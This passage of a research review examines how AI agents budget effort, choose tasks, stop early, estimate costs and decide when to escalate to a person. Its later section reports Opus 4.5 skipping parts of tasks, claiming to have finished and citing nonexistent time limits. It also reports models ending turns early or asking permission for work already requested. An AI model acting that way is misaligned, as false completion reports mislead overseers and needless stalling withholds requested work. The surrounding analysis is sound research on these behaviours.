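| Develop several approaches, compare them and implement the best | 2.4 to 7.4 times as many | About three approaches that the model worked out and dropped |
| Think deeply | 1.6 to 2.2 times as many | More text, but typically no more hypotheses, evidence or checks |
| Be certain | 1.3 to 1.9 times as many | Repeated checks of facts the model had already settled |

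A prompt that only repeated the task led to about as much reasoning as the ordinary prompt, so the extra reasoning came from what the instructions asked for, not their length. Agents succeeded in 96.5% of runs with the ordinary prompt and 95.2% when they had to develop several approaches. The ordinary prompt left little room for improvement, so these results don't show what more reasoning would do on hard tasks. In a separate experiment with harder tasks, higher effort settings helped some models.

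When a user asks for several approaches, a model that develops them is following instructions, and the user may want to compare them. Repeated checking is harder to justify. The 213 runs with the most redundant checks typically cost 18 times as much as runs with none, and they were no more successful. In the most extreme case, an agent reran a test suite six times after it had passed.

Some of that difference may come from the harness. Claude Code, which used about half of its tool calls to run tests, cost 5 to 30 times as much per success as PI.DEV, a harness with a much shorter standing prompt. Vats and Golev also compared harnesses in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*. They found that tokens per solved task differed by up to 40 times, while success rates for a given model differed by no more than 8 percentage points.

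How much users can save by lowering the effort also depends on the harness. In DeepSeek's harness, which requested a lot of reasoning by default, automatic control of the effort setting cut Sonnet 5's average cost per run from $0.28 to $0.07, and all 15 runs still succeeded. The same control saved only about 19% in Claude Code.

These results suggest that the model's effort depends more on habits from training and on instructions than on weighing each step's benefit against an internal cost. Telling the model to limit its effort can also cause failures. When a task's specification was ambiguous, agents told to do only what was sufficient failed in 3 of 5 runs because they didn't read the file containing the requirements. Under the ordinary prompt, none of the 5 runs failed.

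### Models avoid long lists of tedious work

Another way to look for a cost is to observe which tasks models choose. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, gave 20 models a series of choices between two tasks. The model had to name its choice on the first line of its reply and then do the chosen task.

The test for aversion to tedium gave models a choice between two versions of the same task, one exactly twice the size of the other. The three tedious types of task were converting temperatures, converting numbers to Roman numerals and sorting words alphabetically. The three creative types were writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms. For most types, the choices ranged from 5 versus 10 items to 80 versus 160.

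A model might choose the shorter list just to write less, so Wang and colleagues compared tedious and creative tasks at the same output length. For each model and type of task, they fitted the curve

P(chooses the shorter version) = σ(a + b × log₂ T)

where T is the average number of tokens the shorter version takes and σ converts any number into a probability. They averaged the probability over the model's usual range of lengths and subtracted the average for creative tasks from the average for tedious ones. A gap of 0.3 would mean that the model chose the shorter version 30 percentage points more often when the work was tedious.

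The models usually chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious. Wang and colleagues plot this difference for each model but don't give an average. The difference tended to be larger in more capable models. Its correlation with a general index of capability was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 among the nine that don't reason. With so few models, the second correlation could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

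The same researchers also tested a preference they call "leisure"-seeking. They had each model write 20 essays on any topic, and another model labeled 84% of the essays contemplative. They then had a language model write 20 questions that would lead to answers like these essays, and mixed these questions with 180 others from nine Quora categories.

Nearly every model favored the questions based on free writing over all other categories, often by hundreds of Elo points, the unit of chess ratings. The gap between a model's most and least favored categories was typically over 600 points. A 600-point gap corresponds to choosing the most favored category over the least favored about 97% of the time.

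This effect is large, but effort may not explain it. A language model wrote the leisure questions, while people wrote the others, and models preferred well-written questions in general. They also avoided obscene questions and questions with honest answers the user wouldn't want to hear, regardless of answer length. When free to do as they liked, more capable models wrote longer essays and made more tool calls, which is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to save tokens.

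In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) first asked five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate how motivated they were to do each of about 1,300 tasks, on a scale up to 100. The ratings were consistent when the researchers asked again, with an average correlation of 0.88. The models tended to give high ratings to coding tasks and low ratings to repetitive tasks, such as counting from one to a billion.

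In a separate session, the models chose between two tasks. When a model made the same choice twice, it had rated the chosen task 12 points higher than the other on average. The researchers stopped the model after it had named its choice and given a reason, just before it would have started work. The model couldn't have known it would be stopped, so this doesn't undermine the choice, but the experiment doesn't show that the model would have completed the task.

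When the models carried out tasks one at a time, the ratings they gave beforehand correlated at only 0.18 with the length of their answers and 0.31 with another model's judgment of their effort. A low rating is therefore a better predictor of which task a model will choose than of how much it will write.

*AI Revealed Preferences* has the stronger design because the model has to do what it chose. Wang and colleagues argue that the work serves as the stake, as money would in an experiment with people. However, a stake makes choices more honest only if the chooser cares about it. If doing 160 conversions is no burden to a model, having to do them gives it no reason to choose carefully.

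### Would a better alternative increase the avoidance?

If opportunity cost explains why models avoid tedious tasks, they should avoid these tasks more when something better is available. The tedium test doesn't measure this, because both options contain the same kind of work and the run ends after either one, so choosing the shorter list doesn't free the model to do anything else.

The tedious and creative tasks leave a model with the same alternatives, as in Charney's example of the clock and the spacecraft, so opportunity cost alone can't explain why models treat them differently. The tedious task must have a higher direct cost or a smaller gain than the creative one.

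Nahum and colleagues made one of two tasks more attractive by adding that completing it successfully would earn the model $1,000. The models then chose it over the other task more often. This is a weak test, since any system that responds to rewards would do the same. Otto and Daw's experiments with people were a stronger test because they changed the value of time without changing the task.

A similar experiment with models could give them a fixed number of tokens and a list of 80 temperatures to convert, and let them stop at any point. In some runs they could use the remaining tokens for free writing, and in others for another list of temperatures. If opportunity cost matters, models should stop sooner or make more mistakes when free writing comes next. If they only avoid tedium, the next task should make little difference. Neither *AI Revealed Preferences* nor *Motivation in Large Language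 Models* includes such a test.

### Why models might avoid tedious work

Developers sometimes penalize long outputs in training, which could teach a model to prefer short tasks. Wang and colleagues reject this explanation because a general penalty would apply equally to creative tasks of the same length. But developers might penalize length mainly on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. A model trained this way could learn to be brief on conversions and sorting but not on metaphors, which would produce the same gap.

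Models also have a reason to expect failure when their answers can be checked. All three tedious tasks in the experiment have right and wrong answers, while the creative ones don't. If a model gets each conversion right 99% of the time, it has a 45% chance of completing a list of 80 without a mistake, but a 20% chance with a list of 160. Training for correct answers could favor the shorter list even if the model had no aversion to repetition. The prompt also told the models not to show their working, which may have increased the risk of mistakes.

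Nahum and colleagues provide some support for this explanation, because their models strongly avoided a task when the prompt described it as probably too difficult and the effort as pointless. But more capable models had larger gaps, even though they should make fewer mistakes on long lists. Researchers could separate tedium from the risk of error by using repetitive work that is almost impossible to get wrong, such as copying the same sentence repeatedly, and creative work with strict rules that a program can check.

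Models may also avoid effort because they imitate people, who often write about how much they dislike repetitive work. Nahum and colleagues asked 162 people how motivated a typical person or a typical AI system would be to do each of 60 tasks. The models' ratings of their own motivation had a correlation of 0.47 with the answers about people and 0.39 with the answers about AI systems. For example, participants expected people, but not AI systems, to be keen to volunteer at an animal shelter, and the models reported high motivation to do so.

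Descriptions in training text can also change what a model does. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained some copies of an open model mostly on invented documents about AI users who wanted to help others, and other copies mostly on documents about users who wanted to exploit others. The second group sent less money to strangers in a simulated trust game. The experiment did not involve tedium, but the same method could test whether models avoid tedious work because they imitate people. Researchers could train one copy on documents in which people enjoy sorting lists and another on documents in which people hate it, then have both choose between short and long lists again.

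Wang and colleagues favor the view that models have stable preferences that their developers didn't intend. More capable models made more consistent choices between questions, with fewer cycles in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. But for occupational tasks, the evidence of consistency was much weaker once the researchers excluded models that tended to favor either the first or the second option listed.

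A stable preference is also compatible with the other explanations. A model could acquire one by imitating people or by learning in training that long lists lead to mistakes. So far, these two sources seem the most likely, and a penalty that applies equally to all long outputs seems the least likely. The experiments can't rule out a mixture, partly because *AI Revealed Preferences* didn't include models that hadn't yet been trained to act as assistants.

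If the work a model avoids were a cost to it, as effort is to a person, the prospect of work it prefers should also act as a reward. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and Ackerman that tried to use models' preferences to improve their performance and found no reliable effect. A model can therefore choose one task over another without the preference acting as an incentive.

Neither research team claims that models experience anything when they choose. The models in Nahum and colleagues' study described some tasks as tedious or a chore. But people use these words about the same tasks, so a model could have learned them from human writing without feeling bored.

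## How do wrong estimates change when an agent stops, continues or cuts a task down?

The rule for continuing or stopping is to compare the expected gain from more work with its cost, so a wrong estimate does harm only if it changes which looks larger.

### One job at two prices

Suppose a job has an 80% chance of yielding $500, so its expected gain is $400. The agent would use $5 in tokens, and nobody is waiting for the result. It should go ahead, because the expected profit is $395. But if it estimates the cost as 40 hours of human work at $100 an hour, or $4,000, the job looks like an expected loss of $3,600.

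The agent would turn this job down only if it estimated the cost at more than $400, 80 times the real figure. In Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's October tests, forecasts of working time were typically off by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8, and even an overestimate by a factor of 3.8 would put the cost at only $19. Errors of that size matter when a job is barely worthwhile. If the expected gain were $12, an agent that estimated the cost at $19 would decline.

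An underestimate can make an agent continue when it should stop. Suppose a bug fix is worth $500, but after a long search the chance of success is down to 10% and the remaining work would cost $80. The expected gain is only $50, so the agent should stop. If it estimates that the work will cost $20, it continues. After spending the $20, it may again expect to need just $20 more, and it continues again because money already spent doesn't count in the decision. An agent that always expects to be nearly finished can keep going until some outside limit ends the run.

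Users are more likely to notice when an agent underestimates the cost of a job, because the extra spending shows up on the bill. When an agent overestimates the cost and turns the job down or does a smaller one instead, nobody learns what the full job would have cost.

### Large jobs that agents might decline

Agents that estimate their work on a human timescale could avoid large jobs in particular. According to this argument, an agent does a small job that it expects to take hours, but declines a large one that it expects to take weeks, or does only part of it. The jobs it avoids would be the ones where agents have the greatest advantage over people.

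Programmers' stories fit this description. In one, an agent finishes the first phase of a plan in four minutes, estimates that the second will take one or two weeks, and asks whether to proceed. In another, an agent decides that a full refactoring (reorganizing the code without changing what it does) is out of scope for the session and patches a single spot instead. Agents also split one coherent change into phases that a human team would need but an agent may not.

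So far only anecdotes support this argument, and each has other possible explanations. A small patch is easier for a person to review than a refactoring, and splitting work into phases lets the person catch a mistake before the agent builds on it. Measured forecasts also fit the argument poorly, because agents overestimated their time most on short tasks and least on long ones.

An agent's plan may estimate how long a task would take a person, but that estimate doesn't necessarily affect the work. The agent that planned a month for a feature still built it in eleven minutes once the developer approved. On long tasks, models expect to be much faster than a person, so an agent could write the human estimate in a plan and act on its own shorter estimate.

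### Recognizing a run that will fail

The evidence for the opposite error is better. In BAGEN, Lin and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B on four kinds of task: solving Sokoban puzzles, in which one wrong push of a box can make the puzzle unsolvable; answering questions that need several searches; repairing software from SWE-bench; and managing the simulated warehouse.

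Each model first did the task without a budget while the researchers recorded the run. They replayed the recording to the same model, pausing after every turn except the last. At each pause, the model saw the history and the resources used so far. It had to give a range for how much more it would need to finish within a set budget, or answer "impossible". The researchers kept these questions out of the original run because answering them also uses tokens.

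All five models were too optimistic on all four kinds of task, and the weaker models were the most optimistic. When an estimated range missed the real figure, it was more often too low than too high. The models must have underestimated how much new work was left. The history that a harness re-sends with every call can't explain the low estimates, because the token budgets counted each token only once.

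Models that were better at a task weren't reliably better at predicting its cost (the correlation was only about 0.35). Opus answered the most search questions correctly, 75.8%, but its predicted cost ranges contained the actual cost 23.1% of the time, compared with 36.5% for Sonnet. Seeing more of the run didn't always improve a model's judgments. Gemini judged Sokoban puzzles much better over the whole run than at the first turn, while Qwen's judgments of software repairs got worse.

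The models were also slow to recognize failure. On runs that eventually failed, more than 70% of their answers still gave a range, which counted as predicting success, after 60% of the budget was gone. This share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

Lin and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if the harness had ended each run the first time the model output "impossible". Depending on the model, this would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used on failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The results varied a good deal between tasks. In the table, a false alarm is an "impossible" during a run that later succeeded. The ranges in the table cover the five models.

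| Task | Tokens saved on failed runs | Reported rate of false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Search questions | 0% to 19% | 0% to 1.2% |
| Sokoban | 11% to 48% | 0% to 1.5% |
| Software repair | 7% to 51% | 0% |
| Warehouse | 42% to 91% | 3.9% to 14.8% |

The rule looks most promising for software repair, where no model raised a false alarm, although each had only 18 to 40 failed runs there. It is riskier in the warehouse than the rates suggest, because a single false alarm ends a run and the model could raise one at about ten points in each run. GPT-5.2's 176 false alarms in the warehouse must have come from at least 18 of the 64 runs that met their targets, so the rule would have ended at least 28% of those runs early.

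The researchers chose the cash target and the limits after recording each warehouse run, so the failed runs fell short of requirements the agent had not been trying to meet.

Whether a drop of a few percentage points in the success rate is acceptable depends on what a success is worth. Suppose a run costs $5, 40% of runs fail, and the stopping rule saves half the tokens on failed runs but lowers the success rate by 3 points. The rule then saves an average of $1 per run and loses 3% of the value of a success, so it is worthwhile only if a success is worth less than about $33. On a $500 job, it would lose an average of $15 to save $1. A user with a valuable task might prefer a warning from the agent to an automatic stop.

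### Training a model to predict its budget

Lin and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B to estimate its remaining tokens on Sokoban. Training on example answers taught it to judge whether a run could still succeed within its budget, but not to give good ranges. The untrained model's ranges contained the real figure 10.5% of the time. After training on examples, this rose to mostly between 26% and 54%, except when the examples used very wide ranges. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. After this step, the ranges contained the real figure 47% of the time at best, and their midpoints were typically 28% away from it.

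When the run could still succeed and the range contained the real figure, the reward was

reward = 1.8 × (1 − width of the range ÷ tokens actually left)

with a minimum of zero. If 1,000 tokens were left, a range of 900 to 1,100 would earn 1.44. A range that missed earned nothing, and a correct "impossible" earned 0.2.

Reinforcement learning failed when the model had not seen examples first. The model learned to answer "impossible" every time, which earned 0.1 on average because half the test cases were impossible. That poor score was still higher than the untrained model's average of 0.021. A model that rarely produces a correct range gets few rewards to learn from.

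Coverage rose from 47% to 90% or more when the examples used ranges extending 1,000 tokens on either side of the real figure. But such a range covers most of a 2,500-token budget, so it is of little use to a user. With the same training, coverage was also higher on search questions (57%) and in the warehouse (79%). On software repair, none of the trained model's ranges contained the real figure, and only 29% of its judgments about whether the repair could succeed were correct.

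Models trained on one task and then moved to another kept only 17% to 36% of the reward. They seem to have learned what a particular task costs more than a general way to estimate costs. This limits the value of training an agent on puzzles if it will later write software.

### Stopping early with room to spare

An agent can also cut a task short because it underestimates how many tokens it can still use. *'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, 2025) reports an example from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. As Claude Sonnet 4.5 approached the end of its context window, it began summarizing its work and making quicker decisions. It sometimes cut corners or left tasks unfinished, apparently because it judged that it was running out of space when plenty remained. Its estimates of the tokens remaining were very precise but consistently too low. These errors are odd because Sonnet 4.5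 normally receives a running count of the space left.

Cognition got the model to stop acting as if it were short of space by turning on a million-token window and capping use at 200,000 tokens, the size of its ordinary window. This comes close to testing whether a belief about resources changes behavior, since the apparent space grew fivefold while the usable space stayed the same. However, Cognition published no counts of how often the model stopped early before or after the change.

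Anthropic saw the same behavior, which it calls "context anxiety", when it used Sonnet 4.5 to build applications over several hours. Compacting the conversation wasn't enough to prevent it, so the harness had to start a new agent with an empty context window and notes from the previous one. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5 "largely removed" the behavior, so these fresh starts were no longer necessary.

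*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026 by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, reports a different experience with Opus 4.5, based on one researcher's work with Claude models. Opus 4.5 often declared a task finished just before its context window ran out. Opus 4.6, with a million-token window, tended to do so after roughly 500,000 to 700,000 tokens, though less severely. The researcher mostly gave the models very hard tasks whose results were difficult to check, which may explain why the problem seemed larger than in Anthropic's tests.

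Newer models still do this occasionally. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that in very long sessions the model may suggest a new session or trim its own work, most often when the harness shows it a countdown of remaining tokens. It advises developers to hide the countdown or tell the model that it has plenty of space. Fable 5.1 also sometimes ends its turn before the work is done, by announcing the next step or asking permission for something the user has already requested. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* suggests an instruction that tells the model, among other things, not to stop because a session is long. But much of the instruction's effect comes from its opening sentence, which tells the model that the user isn't watching, so concern about space is probably not the main cause of these early stops.

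Cognition's later experience was better. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), Cognition's head of research says that Fable 5 worked on a task overnight for eight hours and made real progress, while earlier models had stayed on task for an hour at most. This is a customer testimonial published by the company that sells the model, and it doesn't mention context anxiety. None of these accounts gives a rate of early stopping, so they don't show how much rarer it has become.

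The advice to hide the countdown suggests that an accurate count can also lead a model to cut its work down. If so, correcting the model's estimate would not always prevent this.

### Does the estimate cause the decision?

An agent might stop for another reason and mention cost only afterwards. The researcher at Redwood Research found that Opus 4.5 often left out parts of large, loosely specified tasks and then reported that it had finished. When a reviewing agent pointed out the gaps, the model sometimes cited time constraints that did not exist. When the researcher asked whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically said at once that it had not. Models also cited budgets as a reason to finish early, so the researcher advises setting them higher than one would otherwise want.

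Training could produce this behavior even if the model never estimates cost. Developers may penalize long outputs, or a training harness may cut off runs that outgrow the context window and count them as failures. In either case, the model would learn that finishing early is safer. When graders can't easily check the work, training may also reward a model for skipping the parts where a failure would be obvious. Opus 4.5 typically skipped the harder parts, which this last explanation accounts for better than a general shortage of time does. But these observations come from one person and include no counts, and the post presents its explanation of the causes as a guess.

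In *Budget Internalization* (2026), training a model under a token budget shortened its answers much more than stating the budget in the prompt did. The original model averaged 27,300 tokens per answer on competition mathematics problems. Stating a 4,000-token budget in the prompt reduced that average by only 14%, to 23,400, and accuracy stayed at 76.1%. A copy of the model trained under a 4,000-token budget averaged 5,600 tokens, about 80% fewer than the original, even when the prompt didn't mention a budget, and its accuracy was 52.2%.

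Changing the harness can also change how many turns a run takes while the forecast stays nearly the same, so something other than the forecast must explain the difference. Within a given harness, a forecast could still influence when an agent stops.

In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents act on their own judgments. They gave agents questions and a search tool that sometimes returned irrelevant text. Each agent had eight actions in which to search and answer. The researchers asked the agent what it thought of each result in a separate copy of the conversation, so that asking couldn't affect the run.

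The agents called a broken tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. But after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered on at most 7% of questions. On the rest, they kept searching until they ran out of actions. Many could have done better by answering. When the harness made Claude Haiku 4.5 answer at that point, it was right on 114 of 284 questions.

Wrong beliefs about the value of searching don't fully explain this. Zhang and colleagues also asked three small open models to estimate their chances of success if they continued and if they answered immediately. Llama-3.1-8B's estimates favored answering at 595 points, but it answered at only 32 of them.

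Telling the agents what their actions cost changed when they stopped, but mostly not for the right reason. Under the continue-or-stop rule, an agent would stop when repeated useless results lower the expected gain from another search. Small models that knew they had eight actions instead tended to answer on the last one. When they had sixteen, they waited for the sixteenth and succeeded no more often. The researchers then set a penalty of 0.05 per call, against a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The small models still waited for the deadline, while Haiku answered almost every question regardless of what it had found. Only one of the tested models, Qwen3-32B, stopped partly on the evidence.

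Every model succeeded more often with a broken tool when the harness forced the agent to stop after five results that the agent itself had judged useless. BAGEN has a similar stopping rule. In both studies, the model's answers contained useful information, but something outside the model had to act on it.

BAGEN's recordings also show agents continuing past points for which they later gave the forecast "impossible". Outside the warehouse, this happened at least once in 257 of the five models' 774 failed runs, about a third. This is weaker evidence than Zhang and colleagues' result because the original runs had no budget for the agents to stay within.

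### What happens when researchers change the stated budget

These comparisons don't show whether changing an agent's belief would change its behavior. Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment so far, in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*. They ran two open models on small programs with bugs, for a total of 5,835 runs, and separately varied whether the harness enforced a token limit and whether the prompt mentioned it. Some prompts instead contained a neutral sentence of similar length saying that the task was one of a batch of automated evaluations.

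The table shows the main test, in which the larger model attempted 136 repairs four times under each condition. The limit was 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts.

| Condition | Repairs that succeeded | Average tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| No limit, no added sentence | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| No limit, but the prompt states one | 76.5% | 9,281 |
| Limit enforced, no added sentence | 53.5% | 630 |
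| Limit enforced, neutral sentence | 60.7% | 602 |
| Limit enforced and stated | 57.9% | 609 |

The second row is the most relevant because only the stated budget changed. The agent used 8% fewer tokens than it did without the sentence stating the budget, but still six times as many as the budget allowed. When the limit was enforced, stating it gave no benefit over the neutral sentence. The success rate was 2.8 points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.2 points lower to 0.7 points higher. A countdown on every turn and several other wordings did no better.

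These results are evidence that a stated budget doesn't reliably control an agent, but they don't establish whether an estimate does. The harness prompted the agent to try again after every failure, up to ten times, so the agent had little control over when to stop and couldn't cut the task down. Nabi and colleagues also didn't check whether the model believed the stated budget, and a stated limit differs from a belief about how much work the task will take. Larger models that follow instructions more closely might respond more strongly to the budget.

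### An experiment that would settle it

A better test would change only the agent's belief about how much time and money a job will take. Researchers would keep the model, the harness, the task and the real limits the same, and choose tasks that an agent can complete in full, cut down or decline, such as a refactoring that could be reduced to a local patch. They would then randomly assign each run a statement that the agent typically finishes such jobs in ten minutes for $5, a statement that they typically take it 40 hours and cost $4,000, or a neutral sentence. The neutral sentence matters because adding one in Nabi and colleagues' experiment raised the success rate by 7.2 points compared with no sentence.

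The researchers would first ask a separate copy of the agent for its estimate, to check that the statement had changed it. They would then measure how often agents started the full job, how many of the requested parts they finished and how many tokens they used. If early stopping comes from habits learned in training, the groups should behave similarly even though their estimates differ. If agents base their decisions on the estimate, those in the $4,000 group should decline more often or do less.

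A large number in the prompt could also make an agent economize because the agent reads it as a request to save money. To test whether the agent is actually weighing costs, the experiment could state the value of the job and try many different prices. With an 80% chance of earning $500, an agent that follows the rule should accept the job at prices below about $400 and decline it above that. If the reward doubles to $1,000, the switch should move to about $800. An agent that only reacts to large numbers would have no reason to move its switching point with the reward.

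The same method would work for runs that are going badly. Halfway through a difficult repair, the harness could report that similar repairs had needed either $20 or $80 more from that point, with the same chance of success. Researchers could also repeat Cognition's change with random assignment, showing some agents a context window of 200,000 tokens and others one of a million while holding both groups to the same real limit. That would show how often Sonnet 4.5 stopped early because of its estimate of the space it had left, and whether such estimates still affect newer models.

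## How do agents weigh the risk of acting against the cost of asking a person?

An agent that is unsure what to do next can ask a person to decide, which researchers call escalation. Asking takes up the person's attention and may delay the work, but acting without asking risks a mistake. To choose well, the agent needs to know how disruptive the question would be, how harmful a mistake would be, and how likely it is to be right.

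### When a question is worth asking

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a rule for this choice. Suppose the agent would be right with probability p, an error would cost E and asking costs A. If the agent acts, its expected cost is (1 − p) × E. If it asks, the cost is A, assuming that the person always gives the right answer. Asking is cheaper when A < (1 − p) × E, which rearranges to

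ask when p < 1 − A ÷ E

An agent should hand a decision to a person when its probability of being right is below the escalation threshold, which equals 1 − (cost of asking ÷ cost of an error). If asking costs $5 and an error costs $100, the threshold is 0.95. An agent that mistakenly puts the cost of asking at $25 would use a threshold of 0.75. At 85% confidence, it would act, accepting an expected loss of $15 to avoid a $5 question.

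Overconfidence can produce the same behavior. An agent that uses the correct threshold of 0.95 but overestimates its accuracy by 20 points will act whenever its true chance of being right is above 0.75. Knowing when the agent asks isn't enough to tell whether it gives too much weight to the downsides of asking or overestimates its accuracy.

### Which thresholds models use

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models from four families on records of real human decisions. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would keep a booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. Each case came with the accuracy of a simple prediction, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. After predicting, the model chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate.

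Every model escalated less often as the stated accuracy rose, but some escalated far more than others. The researchers fitted a line to each model's escalation rates and defined its implicit threshold as the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. This threshold was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B it was over 100%, so the line predicts that they would usually escalate even when certain to be right. The threshold did not consistently rise or fall with model size, as it was higher for the larger of the two Qwen3.5 models but lower for the larger of the two GPT-5 models.

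By the rule, a model with a 53% threshold treats a question as 47% as bad as an error, and a model with a 91% threshold treats it as 9% as bad. The prompts in this part of the study didn't say how bad a question or an error would be, so none of these thresholds was wrong. But a company that replaced one model with another could get many more questions or many more mistakes, even if it changed nothing else.

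To estimate each model's implicit estimate of its own accuracy, the researchers removed the statement of accuracy and measured how often the model escalated. They then found the stated accuracy that had led to the same escalation rate. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case (66%). GPT-5-mini's implied accuracy averaged 80%, close to its actual 78%, but it was as much as 38 points too low on some loan decisions and as much as 27 points too high on some comments.

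These self-estimates are indirect. For several models, the escalation rate didn't fall steadily as the stated accuracy rose, so the same rate could match more than one accuracy. Leaving out the stated accuracy might also change how often a model escalates for reasons other than its confidence.

### Telling a model what a mistake costs

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two models that a wrong action would cost four times as much as escalating, so the models should act only when they are more than 75% likely to be right. The table shows how often the models made the right choice between acting and escalating.

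| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs stated, reasoning off or minimal | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs worked best when the model could also reason about them. For Qwen, neither stated costs nor reasoning helped much without the other. When it could reason but wasn't told the costs, it made better predictions but escalated less, so it acted too often.

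Fine-tuning worked even better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that calculated the error rate from the stated accuracy and multiplied it by the cost ratio. With a stated accuracy of 70% and a ratio of 4, for example, the expected cost of acting is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 times the cost of asking, so the model should escalate. The trained model was right almost 100% of the time, even on the film ratings, which were not in its training data.

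When the model wasn't told its accuracy, it was right about 84% of the time. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. At a cost ratio of 50, the threshold is 98%, so the model still escalated with a guess in that range. At a ratio of 4, the guesses were close to the 75% threshold, and the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time. So the training taught it to compare costs but not to judge its own accuracy, which most real tasks don't state.

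Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that models responded less to stated penalties when they had to rely on their own confidence. Ten models, mostly small or from 2025, could answer exam questions or decline. A correct answer earned 1 point, declining earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points, depending on the penalty the researchers set. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. But the models declined about as rarely at high penalties as at low ones, even when prompted to use their confidence to decide.

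When the researchers applied the rule for the models, using each model's stated confidence, every model's score on the hardest questions improved. But with penalties of 10 or more, all ten scores stayed below zero, so declining every question would have scored higher. The models failed to act on their confidence, which was also too high.

A model's stated confidence may partly express its readiness to commit to an answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) tested this by recording a model's confidence in an answer, then letting it either give the answer to a user or say that it didn't know. Confidence was more closely related to whether the model gave the answer than to whether the answer was right. If confidence does partly express readiness to commit, an agent's decision to act can agree with its stated confidence even when neither is good evidence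 that the action is safe.

### Handing over partway through a task

An agent can ask for help before it finishes its work. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) treats the decision to ask as an optimal-stopping problem, in which the agent must decide when to stop gathering information and act on what it has. The helper in the paper is a stronger language model, but the same reasoning applies to asking a person.

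Let b be the agent's current estimate of its chance of success, q the helper's chance of success, H the cost of handing over, and R the cost of the work the agent would still have to do itself. Handing over now is cheaper than finishing alone when

b < q − H ÷ E + R ÷ E

This matches the earlier rule when the helper is perfect and no work is left. If handing over costs $5 and an error costs $100, the threshold is 0.95 with a perfect helper and falls to 0.93 with one who is right 98% of the time. Remaining work raises the threshold, because handing over spares the agent that work. With the 98% helper and $2 of work left, the threshold is 0.95 again. An agent that thought it had $20 of work left would get a threshold of 1.13, so it would hand over even if it were certain.

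This comparison ignores what the agent might learn from its next step. In Shaikh's simulation, the agent alone succeeded on 60% of questions and the helper on 90%, and each of 40 low-cost steps gave a clue about whether the agent was on track. The simple rule handed over 68% of the questions, mostly at the first step, because the agent's initial 60% chance of success was below the 83% threshold there. A rule that waited for more clues handed over only 40% of the questions, and 96% of the final answers were right, compared with 93% under the simple rule.

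Shaikh's central result limits how much poor self-knowledge can cost. A wrong estimate does harm only when it puts the agent on the wrong side of the threshold. The loss is then E times the distance between the true probability and the threshold, and this distance can't be larger than the error in the estimate. On average, therefore,

excess cost ≤ E × average error in the estimated chance of success

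Suppose an agent with a threshold of 0.95 estimates its chance of success at 97% when it is really 85%. It acts, at an expected cost of $15, when asking a person would have cost $5. The $10 loss is within the limit of $12, which is the 12-point error in its estimate times the $100 cost of a failure. The limit holds only if the threshold is right. An agent that wrongly prices asking at $25 would also act at 85% and lose the same $10, even with a perfect estimate of its chances. Shaikh first published the limit for every threshold and later withdrew that version.

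The agent does the most damage when it is confident and wrong. When Shaikh made 30% of the failing cases in the simulation look like successes, accuracy fell from 95% to 86%, and the agent asked for help less often.

Shaikh also tested a simplified version with a small coding model and a larger one on 257 short programming tasks. A separate program estimated the small model's chance of success from its token probabilities and handed the task to the larger model when the estimate fell below a fixed threshold. On average, the handover came 29% of the way through. The share of tasks solved rose from 62% to 75%, and the two models together wrote slightly fewer tokens than the small one alone, although each token from the larger model costs more. The program gave a useful warning quite early, whereas the models in BAGEN usually detected a failing run late. But the larger model could solve only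 54 of the 97 tasks that the small one failed, so handing over a task often did not get it solved.

### What a question costs

The cost of asking also varies. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) divides it into the interruption, the person's time to answer and the delay to the task. The delay depends on what else the agent can do. Suppose the person will take ten minutes to reply and the agent has ten minutes of work that doesn't depend on the answer. Asking before that work causes no delay, while asking after it adds ten minutes. An agent with other work to do may therefore do better to ask earlier than an equally certain agent without any.

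An agent can also look for the answer itself. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the answer is in the user's files, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there. The first search then has a 30% chance of success. Each failure makes it more likely that the files don't contain the answer, so the chance of success falls to 21% for the second search, 14% for the third and 8% for the fourth. After a few failures, asking the user will usually be better than searching again.

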